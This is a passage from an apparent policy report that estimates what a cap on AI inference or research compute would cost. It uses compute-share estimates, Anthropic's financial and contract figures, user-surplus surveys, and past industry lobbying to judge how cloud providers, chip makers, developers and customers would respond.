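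Hosted capacity also matters differently for a cap, because OpenAI may be unable to switch Microsoft's chips from serving customers to research. Including those chips could therefore overstate how much capacity OpenAI can redirect. The effect is smaller at Anthropic. Epoch AI estimated that serving customers through cloud partners took roughly a tenth of Anthropic's compute, based on the $360 million the company reportedly paid those partners as their share of sales in 2025.

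### Who uses the world's AI chips

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier AI divisions of Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Even perfect accounts from these developers would therefore probably leave out most of the industry's compute.

Epoch AI started from chip sales, which by then totalled the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. Data centres need time to install chips, so about 16 million were operating if installation took three months, and about 12 million if it took six. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million, Anthropic probably a little over 1 million, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Together, the three used roughly 20 to 30 percent of the world's operating compute, depending on the installation time and the uncertainty in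 each company's total.

Google and Meta together own about a third of the world's AI compute, but they are harder to assess because they use it for many things. Google rents much of its share to other companies, and both run recommender systems, software that chooses which posts, videos and advertisements people see. Epoch AI's first guess is that their frontier divisions use around half of what the parent companies own, or about 15 percent of the world total. Cloud providers' hosting of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models might add as much as 5 percent. Together these parts come to between 35 and 50 percent.

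Epoch AI describes these estimates as more tentative than its usual data. A longer delay in installing chips would raise the frontier developers' share, because the known capacity of OpenAI and the others would then be part of a smaller world total. The estimate also covers all the compute the five developers use, so it can't be used to work out how much of it serves customers.

The rest of the chips probably run smaller developers' models, open-weight models, recommender systems, image and audio generation, and scientific tools. Epoch AI does not estimate how much compute each uses or how much of that is inference. Much of this activity plainly serves the public, although people scrolling through videos might not think they are using AI. A cap on all AI inference could also restrict these uses, whereas a limit on frontier developers would not.

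OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled that year. In a simple projection by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 percent of the world's AI compute and keep growing at those relative rates. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80 percent within five. Epoch AI does not present this as a forecast. Once the two companies use most of the world's chips, they can hardly keep growing faster than chip production, which could itself keep up only with enormous further investment.

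### Two-thirds of compute for inference

People sometimes put inference at two-thirds of all AI compute, but neither Anthropic's accounts nor Epoch AI's chip estimates yield that figure. Using it to estimate customers' share of compute, or to predict the effect of a cap, would require knowing which companies it covers, whether it includes internal inference, and whether it measures dollars, chips or operations.

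Inference could account for two-thirds of Anthropic's compute spending even if serving customers takes a third. If half of the $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use paid for internal inference, that would be about $2.97 billion. Adding the $3.02 billion for paying and free users would bring inference to $5.99 billion, or 67 percent of all compute spending.

The one-half figure is an assumption, but internal inference is clearly not negligible. CNN Chile reports, citing the amended prospectus, that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September. On that assumption, a regulator told that two-thirds of the company's compute was inference would overstate customers' share by a factor of two if it took all of this to be customer use. It would also be counting internal inference, which supporters of a cap want to limit, as customer use, which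 opponents want to protect.

The share of the world's AI compute that serves customers depends heavily on how companies other than the frontier developers use their chips. Suppose the frontier developers use 45 percent of the world's AI compute and devote 34 percent of that to customers, which is the upper bound for Anthropic. If everyone else devotes 80 percent of their compute to serving users, commercial inference takes about 59 percent of the world total. If they devote only 50 percent, it takes about 43 percent. The 80 and 50 percent figures are invented, because nobody has published a reliable measurement.

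So commercial inference plausibly uses most of the industry's AI compute, but this is unproven, and a growing majority would require still more evidence. In the same example, frontier developers use 34 percent of their chips for commercial inference and everyone else uses 80 percent. If those percentages stay fixed but the frontier developers' share of the world's chips rises from 45 to 80 percent, commercial inference falls from 59 to 43 percent of the total, even though no company has moved a larger fraction of its chips to research. Anthropic, the one frontier developer with a published split, used less than half of its compute to serve customers, and that share was shrinking up to June 2026. A regulator setting a floor or an exemption for another developer would have to measure how that company uses its own chips, since neither Anthropic's split nor an industry average would show this.

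## What a broad cap would cost

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of what an inference cap would cost. The nearest evidence comes from Anthropic's accounts, surveys on what AI is worth to people, studies of programmers, and a few occasions in 2026 when customers could not get as much AI as they wanted.

### From less capacity to lost value

A broad cap leaves a developer with less capacity than it planned for. If part of the cut falls on customers, the developer has to ration their use or raise its prices. It can ration by limiting each customer's weekly use, or by reserving its best model for people who pay extra.

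When customers use less, Anthropic loses revenue quickly. According to The Indian Express, customers who pay by usage brought in about 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026. Subscribers on a fixed fee may keep paying for a while after their limits tighten, so they lose service before the company loses money. Anthropic's costs fall much less than its revenue, because it owes most of its largest suppliers a minimum payment whether or not it uses the capacity.

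Customers also lose whatever the service was worth to them above its price, which economists call their surplus. If a programmer pays $5 for work that saves her $60 worth of time, a cap that prevents the work costs the developer $5 in revenue and the programmer $55 in surplus.

Firms that have built a model into their products would also have to find a replacement, test it and perhaps rewrite software around it if a cap cut their supply. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied purchases through Microsoft's cloud and through OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models. They found that more than half of firms relied on a single model in any given month, and that most firms using several still sent over 90 percent of their work to one. A firm whose supplier cuts its quota can move to a competitor only if the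 competitor has room, which it may not have under an industry-wide cap.

### A 20 percent cut at Anthropic

If a regulator had cut Anthropic's total compute by 20 percent in the first half of 2026, the company would have lost $1.79 billion worth of the $8.95 billion in compute it paid for. A cap on inference alone would work slightly differently, but the company's accounts do not separate inference from training.

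If the rule let Anthropic choose what to reduce, the company could have taken the whole cut from training, research and internal use, which cost at least $5.93 billion by Tom's Hardware's estimate. That work would have shrunk by about 30 percent. Anthropic would not have lost any sales immediately, but customers would have been worse off later because the models would have improved more slowly.

Suppose the rule also cut service to paying customers by 20 percent. Anthropic spent $2.38 billion serving them and took in $16.29 billion, about $6.80 per dollar spent. A fifth of that service cost about $0.48 billion to provide and, at the average rate, brought in about $3.3 billion.

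That would have been a heavy loss for a company whose operating loss for the half-year was $693 million. Some costs would have fallen along with sales. By Tom's Hardware's figures, partner fees and marketing were about 19% of revenue. The operating loss would have grown to about $3.3 billion even if those costs had fallen in proportion to sales, and to about $4 billion if they had not fallen at all.

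But Anthropic might have avoided most of this by dropping its free users. Free access cost at most $0.64 billion, and 20 percent of all service, paid and free, cost about $0.60 billion. If free access cost close to that maximum, the company could have cut total service by 20 percent by ending nearly all free access, without turning away any paying customers. Its revenue would have held up at first, but it would later have lost the subscriptions that some free users would have gone on to buy.

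The length of the restriction matters as much as its initial size. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts growth in Anthropic's compute spending at about fourfold a year. At that rate, a one-off cut of 20 percent would set the company back about two months. If the regulator instead froze compute at the reduced level, after a year Anthropic would have a fifth of the compute it would otherwise have had.

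### Average revenue and the least valuable service

The $3.3 billion estimate assumes that the service Anthropic withdrew would have earned as much as the average. In practice, the company would try to withdraw whatever earned least. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of use on OpenRouter, suggests this is feasible. It describes enterprises that pay high prices for critical tasks alongside hobbyists and routine software pipelines that move to whatever is cheap. Anthropic also says it does not want some of its revenue. It estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its policies or commercial terms. A shortage of capacity would give the company a good reason to find such customers sooner.

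Higher prices would recover part of the remaining loss. The amount depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use falls when the price rises by 1 percent. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues estimated an elasticity just above one by comparing what different hosting companies charged for the same model from day to day. The table applies three possible elasticities to a 20 percent reduction in Anthropic's paid service, assuming for simplicity that the company sells everything by the token and raises its price until demand matches the smaller supply.

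| Elasticity of demand | Price rise | Change in half-year revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 32% | Up $0.9 billion |
| 1.1 | 22% | Down $0.3 billion |
| 2 | 12% | Down $1.7 billion |

Anthropic does better than the average suggests in all three cases, and in one it earns more than it did before the cap. The middle row is closest to the published estimate, but Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues call that estimate preliminary. The estimate also measures how readily buyers switch hosts for the same model, which is easier than switching from Claude to another model or doing without AI.

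The effect of a cap on developers' revenue depends largely on which companies it covers. If it covered only Anthropic, many customers would leave for OpenAI when prices rose, so demand would be elastic and Anthropic would lose a lot of revenue. If it covered every developer, customers would have few alternatives, and developers could raise prices while losing much less business. *State of AI* calls market-wide demand inelastic, although the effect of price is hard to isolate because models that differ in price usually differ in quality too. An industry-wide cap might therefore do little harm to developers' revenue while costing their customers a great deal.

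### What users would lose

The best available measure of what ordinary users would lose comes from *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026). In March 2026 the researchers surveyed about 1,900 American adults who use AI tools. They asked each person to accept or refuse one sum, drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500, in return for giving up all such tools for a month. They used the share who accepted each sum to work out how much compensation users would need.

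The average was $124.50 a month, which across 115 million users comes to a surplus of about $172 billion a year in the United States alone. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare this with the roughly $14 billion that the main chatbot companies were forecast to earn from consumers worldwide in 2025. The market is growing fast and that forecast is from an earlier year, so the ratio of twelve to one is probably too high for 2026, but the surplus is clearly much larger than what consumers pay.

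The survey may overstate how much people value chatbots, because the choices were hypothetical and people who answer online surveys may value digital services more than others do. It may also understate that value, because 12 percent of respondents refused even $500 and the calculation treats $500 as the most they could want. The calculation also leaves out harms such as lost expertise, and any effect of AI on scientific discovery.

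The most useful finding for a cap is that users value these tools very unevenly. Half of users would have accepted about $11 a month or less, so that half holds under 5 percent of the total surplus. A cap that excluded a random fifth of users would destroy about $34 billion of surplus a year, while one that excluded the half who valued the tools least would destroy less than $8 billion.

A real cap would probably fall between these, because developers cannot see how much each person values the service. Ending free access would remove many people who hardly care about it, but also some who value it a good deal and cannot afford to pay. Weekly usage limits affect heavy users most, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that frequency of use was the strongest predictor of a high valuation. Even so, heavy users may value their last hour of use each week less than other people value their first.

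The survey asked about losing every AI tool at once, so its figures apply better to an industry-wide cap than to a cap on one company. Users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude did not differ measurably in how much they valued access, and neither did people who used several tools. Most users could probably switch to another chatbot with little loss if it had capacity.

### What businesses get from the output

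Businesses' surplus is harder to measure, but their spending suggests that it is substantial. The Financial Express reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, up from about 950 a year earlier. Around 250 brought in at least $10 million. Existing customers were spending about nine times as much as they had a year before. This spending is good evidence that managers expect Claude to be worth its price, but weaker evidence that it has raised profits, since a firm may also spend heavily on experiments or because it fears falling behind.

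The most detailed evidence on output comes from software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with someone who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, then compared their output. The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types; agents that work alongside a programmer; and agents that work alone.

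Programmers who adopted all three committed 180 percent more code changes and worked on 50 percent more projects, but published only 30 percent more releases. The number of new apps rose across four large app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang attribute the gap to the human work of reviewing AI-written code and deciding what to release, which faster writing does not speed up very much. If reviewers already have more code than they can check, a cap that removed some of it would reduce finished software by less than the volume of lost code suggests. The estimates for the first two generations of tool, 10 and 20 percent more releases, account for roughly the whole 30 percent, so agents that work alone seem to have added many changes but few releases.

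The study does not cover software that companies write for their own use, which may account for much of the value. It also compares programmers who use the tools with those who do not, whereas a 20 percent cut would leave most use in place. The effect on all programmers may also be much smaller than the effect on adopters. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) used a classifier to detect AI-written functions in the work of 160,000 developers. It estimated that AI wrote 29 percent of Python functions in the United States and had raised quarterly code contributions by 3.6 percent.

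### Three real shortages

Customers have already experienced partial versions of a cap. In 2026 demand from Anthropic's customers grew faster than the company could add servers, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* describes paying customers who ran into usage limits and outages. Anthropic capped use during peak hours and scheduled training around those hours. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude*, had already observed this scheduling at one group of data centres, where Anthropic paused training runs by day and resumed them in the evening. When chips were scarce at a given hour, Anthropic prioritised customers over research. That does not establish how it would divide a permanent cut, because a run paused during the day can catch up overnight.

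OpenAI responded to Anthropic's peak-hour caps by announcing that it would double its own limits. Customers of a company that rations can benefit from such competition, but an industry-wide cap would restrict it. Even with the peak-hour caps, Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026. Its customers got far more inference than before, though less than they wanted, whereas an industry-wide cap could reduce the amount they already have.

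In the third quarter Anthropic paid extra for computing capacity to get out of a shortage. Asianet Newsable reports that the company named its $5 billion of more expensive short-term capacity as a primary cause of a $567 million operating loss, after a profit of nearly $1 billion in the previous quarter. A company that pays above the usual rate for extra chips must expect them to be worth more than that rate. A cap would take this option away, because paying more would not let the company exceed a legal limit.

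Figures for the same quarter give a rough check on how far average revenue overstates the value of extra capacity. In the second quarter Anthropic earned $2.08 for every dollar it spent on compute for all purposes, which implies compute spending of about $5.6 billion. In the third quarter it spent $9.86 billion. Revenue rose by $5.4 billion while compute spending rose by about $4.3 billion, so each additional dollar of compute came with about $1.26 of additional revenue. That is well below the average, as one would expect if the most valuable customers had been served first. But the new capacity was more expensive, some of it probably went to research, and sales also depend on how good the models are, so the comparison is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

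A government order caused the most abrupt interruption. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable model for general use, on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using it, on national security grounds. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it withdrew the model from everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It restored general access on 1 July.

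The order removed one model without reducing Anthropic's capacity. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), customers kept all of the company's models except Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Because Fable 5 had been available for only three days, few firms could have come to depend on it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig nonetheless pointed out, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, that the effect on business went well beyond foreign users, and that companies may build such models into internal tools and autonomous agents. Withdrawing a model that firms had relied on for a year would have been much more damaging and a much better test of disruption.

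The situation after Fable 5 returned was closer to what a cap would produce. Anthropic let subscribers spend up to half of their weekly allowance on the model and planned to charge them separately for it after a week. Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026) lists the price as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. An Anthropic engineer said the model would rejoin the standard plans when "capacity allows". Subscribers objected, and the company extended their access by several days. A developer under a cap would probably meet the same resistance whenever it tried to ration by price, and might fall back on quotas, which do less to protect the most valuable uses.

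### Limiting research alone

A limit on research alone would avoid most of these losses and might at first reverse them. Anthropic already had more demand than it could serve, and dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026) reported in October that the company was still struggling to get enough capacity from the large cloud providers. There would therefore be some immediate buyers for capacity that could no longer be used for research.

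The company would soon have to cut its prices to find enough customers. If Anthropic had moved the $1.79 billion in the example from research to customers, its paid service would have grown by 75 percent. Selling the extra service at the average rate would have brought in another $12.3 billion, but that estimate is far too optimistic. With a price elasticity of demand of 1.1, Anthropic would have had to cut prices by about 40 percent to sell everything, and revenue would have risen by only $0.9 billion. With an elasticity of 2, it would have had to cut prices by about a quarter, and revenue would have risen by $5.3 billion. Anthropic could have served its backlog of unmet demand before cutting prices, but the size of that backlog is not public. A 70 percent customer floor would require an even larger shift and therefore deeper price cuts.

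Lower prices hurt the developer but help its customers, who would get 75 percent more service while paying about the same in total, even if revenue hardly rose. That gain could offset a large part of what they lose from the limit slowing research, at least in the first months.

It is uncertain how long buyers would keep absorbing extra capacity. Anthropic's revenue rose by about 145 percent in the second quarter of 2026 and by about 47 percent in the third. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* raises the possibility that demand for Anthropic's products is nearing saturation, in which case freed capacity would be hard to sell. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown largely to competitors' better models and expects Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 to restore growth. If he is right, demand depends on research, which the limit would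 slow. Limiting all developers would at least stop any one of them from falling behind, but if only Anthropic were limited, it could lose customers even as it gained the capacity to serve them.

Prices in the wider market also suggest that new models sustain demand. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues found that models that were the best available in 2023 had become about a thousand times cheaper, while the average price buyers paid per token had stayed roughly constant because buyers kept moving to better models. Developers selling more of an ageing model could not count on holding its price. The price might fall more slowly under a research limit, though, because better models and more efficient methods help make old models cheap. Many buyers also do not need the latest model, and for work such as translation and role-play they mostly chose models well below the frontier.

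The lasting cost of a research limit is the delay to better and cheaper models. Anthropic said that Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, cut the cost of typical workloads by about 25 percent compared with Fable 5. A customer who spends $100,000 on such work every six months would therefore miss out on about $25,000 in savings if the newer model arrived six months late. Customers would also go without any new capabilities during the delay.

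User surveys give a rough sense of the larger sum. Between July 2025 and March 2026, the average value that American users placed on their AI tools rose from $98 to $124.50 a month. If better models caused the whole increase, holding models at their July 2025 standard would have cost the 115 million users of March 2026 about $37 billion a year. Better models may also have attracted some of the 17 million people who started using AI over that period, which would raise the figure. But better models do not always add value for ordinary users. *What is generative AI worth?*, Nguyen's update of the same research, puts total surplus at $183 billion in July 2026 and finds that it grew after March only because more people were using AI. The average value per user fell slightly, even though developers had released stronger models.

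The cost of a longer delay depends on how much AI will eventually add to the economy, and economists disagree widely about that. *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026) contrasts Daron Acemoglu, who argued in 2024 that very large gains were hard to derive from the tasks AI was meant to perform, with Erik Brynjolfsson, who sees the potential for massive productivity gains. Acemoglu wrote before coding agents were widely used, but evidence from software releases suggests that even those agents have so far increased finished output much less than the amount of code. If gains stay that modest, most customers could afford a year's delay, but if Brynjolfsson is right, the delay could cost far more than any interruption to present services.

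## Who would resist a cap, and what each stands to lose

No cloud provider, chip maker or frontier developer appears to have taken a public position on an inference cap. The best evidence of how they would respond is how a cap would affect their income and how they responded to earlier rules on chips and cloud computing. Contracts matter a great deal because they determine who pays for a chip that can no longer legally be used.

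### Who pays for idle chips

By early November 2026 Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. A further amendment to its prospectus raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of that, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) reports that about $214 billion of the earlier $895 billion was subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing and regulatory approvals.

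Many of the contracts are take-or-pay, so Anthropic owes a minimum whether or not it uses the capacity. The table lists the largest ones. The exit terms come from Tom's Hardware, and the minimum owed to Google is the amended figure from Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.

| Supplier | Amount | When Anthropic can leave | Who loses if a cap on Anthropic idles the chips |
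|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161 billion in equipment leases | Only on default | Anthropic |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion, to 2033 | If Google commits a serious breach | Anthropic |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in January and March 2027 | SpaceXAI, after the notice period |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion, to 2036 | If Amazon commits a serious breach | Anthropic |
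| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion, to 2033 | If Microsoft commits a serious breach, or for capacity it has not delivered | Anthropic for delivered capacity, Microsoft for the rest |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion, into 2033 | For a serious breach, or missed delivery or availability targets | Anthropic, once Nscale delivers |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion, into 2034 | For a serious breach or missed delivery; either side can end most of it if Lambda does not secure a site in time | Anthropic, once Lambda delivers |

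Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon also contain a true-up, so if Anthropic promised to spend $10 billion and a cap let it use only $8 billion of capacity, it would still pay the other $2 billion.

SpaceXAI, the AI subsidiary of Elon Musk's SpaceX, has much less protection. Anthropic expects to pay it about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, or $37 billion a year. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals, including this one, will cost about $103 billion a year on average at full delivery. A 20 percent cut would be about $21 billion a year. Anthropic could take the whole cut from the SpaceXAI contracts and keep the chips it would have to pay for anyway.

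SpaceX would lose a large share of its revenue if a cap led Anthropic to return the chips it rents. SpaceX attributed 34.5 percent of its third-quarter revenue to an unnamed "Customer B", which Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. *SpaceX-Aktie vor Mega-Rally?* reports an estimate by Kutgun Maral of Evercore ISI that Anthropic's fees will make up 25 to 28 percent of SpaceX's forecast revenue for early 2027. SpaceX could use the returned chips to train its own Grok models, and Musk said it would be willing to take the capacity back, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). But an industry-wide cap would also limit SpaceX and any other developer that might rent the chips.

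Neither Tom's Hardware nor Sean lists a force-majeure clause or a change-of-law clause among Anthropic's ways out of the contracts. A force-majeure clause excuses a party when events beyond its control prevent it from performing, and a change-of-law clause assigns the cost of a new rule. The full contracts may contain them, but a force-majeure clause might not help Anthropic much. Such clauses commonly leave the duty to pay in place, and a limit on what Anthropic may run would not stop Google from supplying working chips.

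A cap on data centres instead of developers could shift the loss to suppliers. If a regulator ordered a site to leave a fifth of its racks switched off, the supplier could not deliver all the capacity it had sold. Anthropic could then cancel the undelivered part of its capacity from Microsoft, and it would owe Nscale nothing for chips that never arrived, because Nscale bills only for capacity that Anthropic has accepted. Even if both caps had the same effect on computing, each side would lobby for the one that put the loss on the other.

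Anthropic could pay for idle chips for some time. It held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and its stock-market listing and a private share sale in November raised roughly $105 billion more. Together, these funds are about three times its commitments for the next twelve months. But it can meet the $451.6 billion due by 2030 only if its revenue keeps growing or investors keep lending. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a podcast early in 2026 that a company buying capacity so far ahead could go bankrupt if its forecast of the rate of growth was off by a year.

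### Cloud providers

Amazon and Google profit from their ties to Anthropic, and a cap would affect each tie differently. They rent computing power to the company, sell its Claude models to their own cloud customers for a fee, and own part of it. They also build models that compete with Claude. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* reports that Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and Google about $23 billion, and that together they have promised another $35 billion on various conditions. Microsoft has similar ties. It committed in 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Microsoft is also a large shareholder in OpenAI.

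The three cloud companies' rental income is well protected against a broad cap because their contracts set minimum payments totaling $276.2 billion, or about $34 billion a year if spread evenly over each contract. Their income from reselling is more exposed. Cloud marketplaces brought in 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, and the fees Anthropic paid its partners, including the cloud companies, rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier. If those fees fell by a fifth along with sales, the partners would lose a little over half a billion dollars every six months.

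Amazon and Google could lose far more as owners of Anthropic shares. At the November offer price, their stakes were each worth more than $100 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). A 10 percent fall from that price would cost each company over $10 billion on paper. Both could therefore have a strong reason to oppose a cap even if it left every rental contract intact.

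A limit on research alone would help the resale business, because developers would have more capacity to sell to customers. It could hurt cloud providers later, though, because most of Anthropic's compute spending goes to its own research and internal use, and a company that had to cut these sharply would have less reason to sign its next contract. Google would also have to restrain its own frontier research. Cloud providers might therefore accept a short research limit while their current contracts run, but fight one that looked permanent.

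### Chip makers and their lenders

Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD earn most of their AI revenue from new chips, so a cap could reduce their sales by a larger percentage than it reduced computing. Suppose customers own 100 chips and plan to own 200 a year later, which means buying 100. If a cap holds them to 160, they will own 20 percent fewer chips than planned but buy 40 percent fewer, 60 instead of 100. A freeze at 100 would leave the makers selling little besides replacements. Sales of the newest chips might fall less if the regulator counted chips instead of operations, since owners would then want the fastest ones they could get.

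A research limit would also delay chip orders, because developers could serve more customers with the chips they took away from research. At Anthropic the delay might be short. Cutting research from 66 percent of its compute to 30 could roughly double the share that served customers, but its spending on paying customers had grown 2.3 times in the previous year. If demand kept growing at that rate, the company would need new chips again within about a year.

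Chip makers have also begun to guarantee their customers' debts. In October 2026 Broadcom announced a $63 billion deal in which banks and the investment firm Blackstone finance a new company that buys Broadcom equipment and leases it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying and the equipment sells for less than 72.5 percent of the outstanding debt, Broadcom must pay the difference. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, relaying Fortune's reporting, puts Broadcom's maximum liability at about $43 billion.

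Suppose that, under a cap, $50 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion. Broadcom would owe $16.25 billion and the lenders would lose the remaining $13.75 billion. An industry-wide cap would make a low sale price more likely, because other developers would have surplus chips at the same time. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA says the Google-designed chips in this deal are harder to lease again than Nvidia's because fewer companies use them.

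Other investors have similar exposure. Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). The buildings, power connections and chips are on other companies' balance sheets, and those companies borrowed on the basis of Anthropic's promise to pay. If a cap were severe enough to make Anthropic break that promise, banks and data-centre owners would oppose it too.

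### How they responded to earlier rules

The closest precedents concern foreign customers and exports. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud providers to check the identity of foreign customers and report when one of them trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Microsoft had recommended know-your-customer checks for powerful AI the year before. Trade groups for cloud and hosting companies opposed the proposal, arguing that it would be costly and push foreign customers towards foreign suppliers. The department had not finalized the rule when the Biden administration left office.

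The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 was closer to a cap. It limited how many advanced chips most countries could import, and it required large US cloud providers to keep at least half of their AI computing in the United States if they wanted a general licence to build abroad. Nvidia and Oracle attacked the rule. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked the new Trump administration to drop the quantity limits for a middle group of countries but keep the security standards. Anthropic supported the rule and wanted parts of it tightened. The administration withdrew it in May 2025, just before most of its requirements were due to take effect.

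Cloud providers and chip makers took opposite sides later that year over the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would have made chip makers offer scarce chips to US buyers before selling them to China. Microsoft backed it publicly, and the Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon had told Senate staff it also supported the bill. Nvidia opposed it. The Senate put the measure in its version of the annual defence bill, but Congress left it out of the final text in December.

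Nvidia also campaigned in 2025 against building kill switches into chips, while Congress was considering the Chip Security Act, which would require exported chips to report their location. Nvidia would probably raise the same objection more strongly against Anthony Aguirre's plan to enforce compute limits through licences held on the chip.

In each case companies judged the rule largely by its effect on their own sales or supplies. Microsoft supported checks on customers and a bill that would bring it more chips, but opposed a rule limiting how much computing it could sell abroad. Anthropic's support for the diffusion rule fits this pattern, because limits on foreign computing would hold back its foreign competitors. A broad inference cap offers cloud providers and chip makers no comparable benefit, so they would probably fight it together. A research limit could divide them, since cloud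 providers would earn resale fees from more sales to customers while chip makers waited for new orders. But the earlier rules mostly restricted business abroad, and the companies might fight harder over their home market.

### Frontier developers

Even so, developers have shown some support for slowing down. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 letter on pacing automated research. Amodei wrote in a September essay that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if developers used the time for safety work (quoted in Moran 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*).

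The letter proposed no particular limit, so endorsing it commits a company to none. Anthropic's prospectus is more guarded. As thezvi reads it, the company will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. Amodei went further on the day of the listing. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes him as promising that "we will pace the training and deployment of AI systems" until Anthropic is confident they are safe. He did not make the promise conditional on competitors, but he left the company to decide when it is confident enough.

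itbb, in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, draws attention to the timing of an earlier statement. Anthropic confidentially filed to list its shares on 1 June 2026 and three days later published an argument for keeping open the option to slow or pause frontier development. One can read this as a company asking for restraint that it does not expect to face. It is also how a company would behave if it sincerely wanted a common limit and thought that stopping alone would only hand its customers to others.

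To see how both could be true, suppose two developers each earn $50 billion a year. If both limit research, neither falls behind, and each keeps about $50 billion or earns somewhat more by selling the freed capacity. If only one does, customers move to the better model, and the restrained company drops to $30 billion while the other rises to $70 billion. Each company prefers a shared limit to slowing down alone, but each would also gain by escaping the limit while its competitor obeyed. A developer can therefore support pacing in general and still lobby for definitions that bind its competitors more than itself.

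Developers' response to a broad cap is easier to predict. They would have strong reason to resist it, because it would reduce revenue that Anthropic needs to meet its fixed payments, with losses of up to $3.3 billion in the half-year example above. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports Anthropic's warning that slower growth could strain its cash and lead to defaults.

Research limits hurt a developer more than the immediate rise in sales would suggest. Anthropic signed its contracts expecting much higher revenue from better models. Thezvi reads its plan as depending on "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI, and reports that the company expects to lose to its competitors otherwise. Under a research limit, the chips it has ordered for 2028 would still arrive, but it would have to use them to sell an older product. Cheaper competitors, including makers of open-weight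 models, could catch up with that product unless the limit held them back too.

Amodei has said that Anthropic plans its purchases around a pessimistic forecast, near the tenth percentile of the growth it thinks possible, so that it can still pay if demand is weak. That margin would absorb a mild or temporary cap, but it was presumably not meant to cover a permanent one, which could hold revenue below the forecast regardless of demand.

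Developers would also disagree about where to set a limit, since a 70 percent customer floor would require much larger changes at Anthropic than at a company that already served mostly customers. A company with the best model might welcome a freeze because it preserved its lead, and its competitors would object for the same reason.

### Business customers and consumers

Companies that buy AI would lose from a broad cap as soon as their supplier rationed them or raised prices. A few are large enough to get attention if they object. Anthropic's top five customers brought in about a quarter of its revenue in 2026, according to Associated Press figures cited by Hindustan Times. But a big customer might do better to negotiate a guaranteed share of the reduced supply than to campaign against the cap, and such a deal would leave smaller firms with more of the shortage.

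A regulator that froze computing capacity at its present level might meet less resistance than one that cut it, even if the freeze eventually cost more. Under a freeze, a developer could protect existing customers by turning new ones away. Delaying new customers is one way for Anthropic to cope with a shortage of computing, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*. Firms that had never used the service would have little reason to complain, and some would not know they had lost anything.

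Under a research limit, business customers who use AI for routine work might gain overall from lower prices. Firms whose products depend on each new model, such as makers of coding tools, would be more likely to side with the developers.

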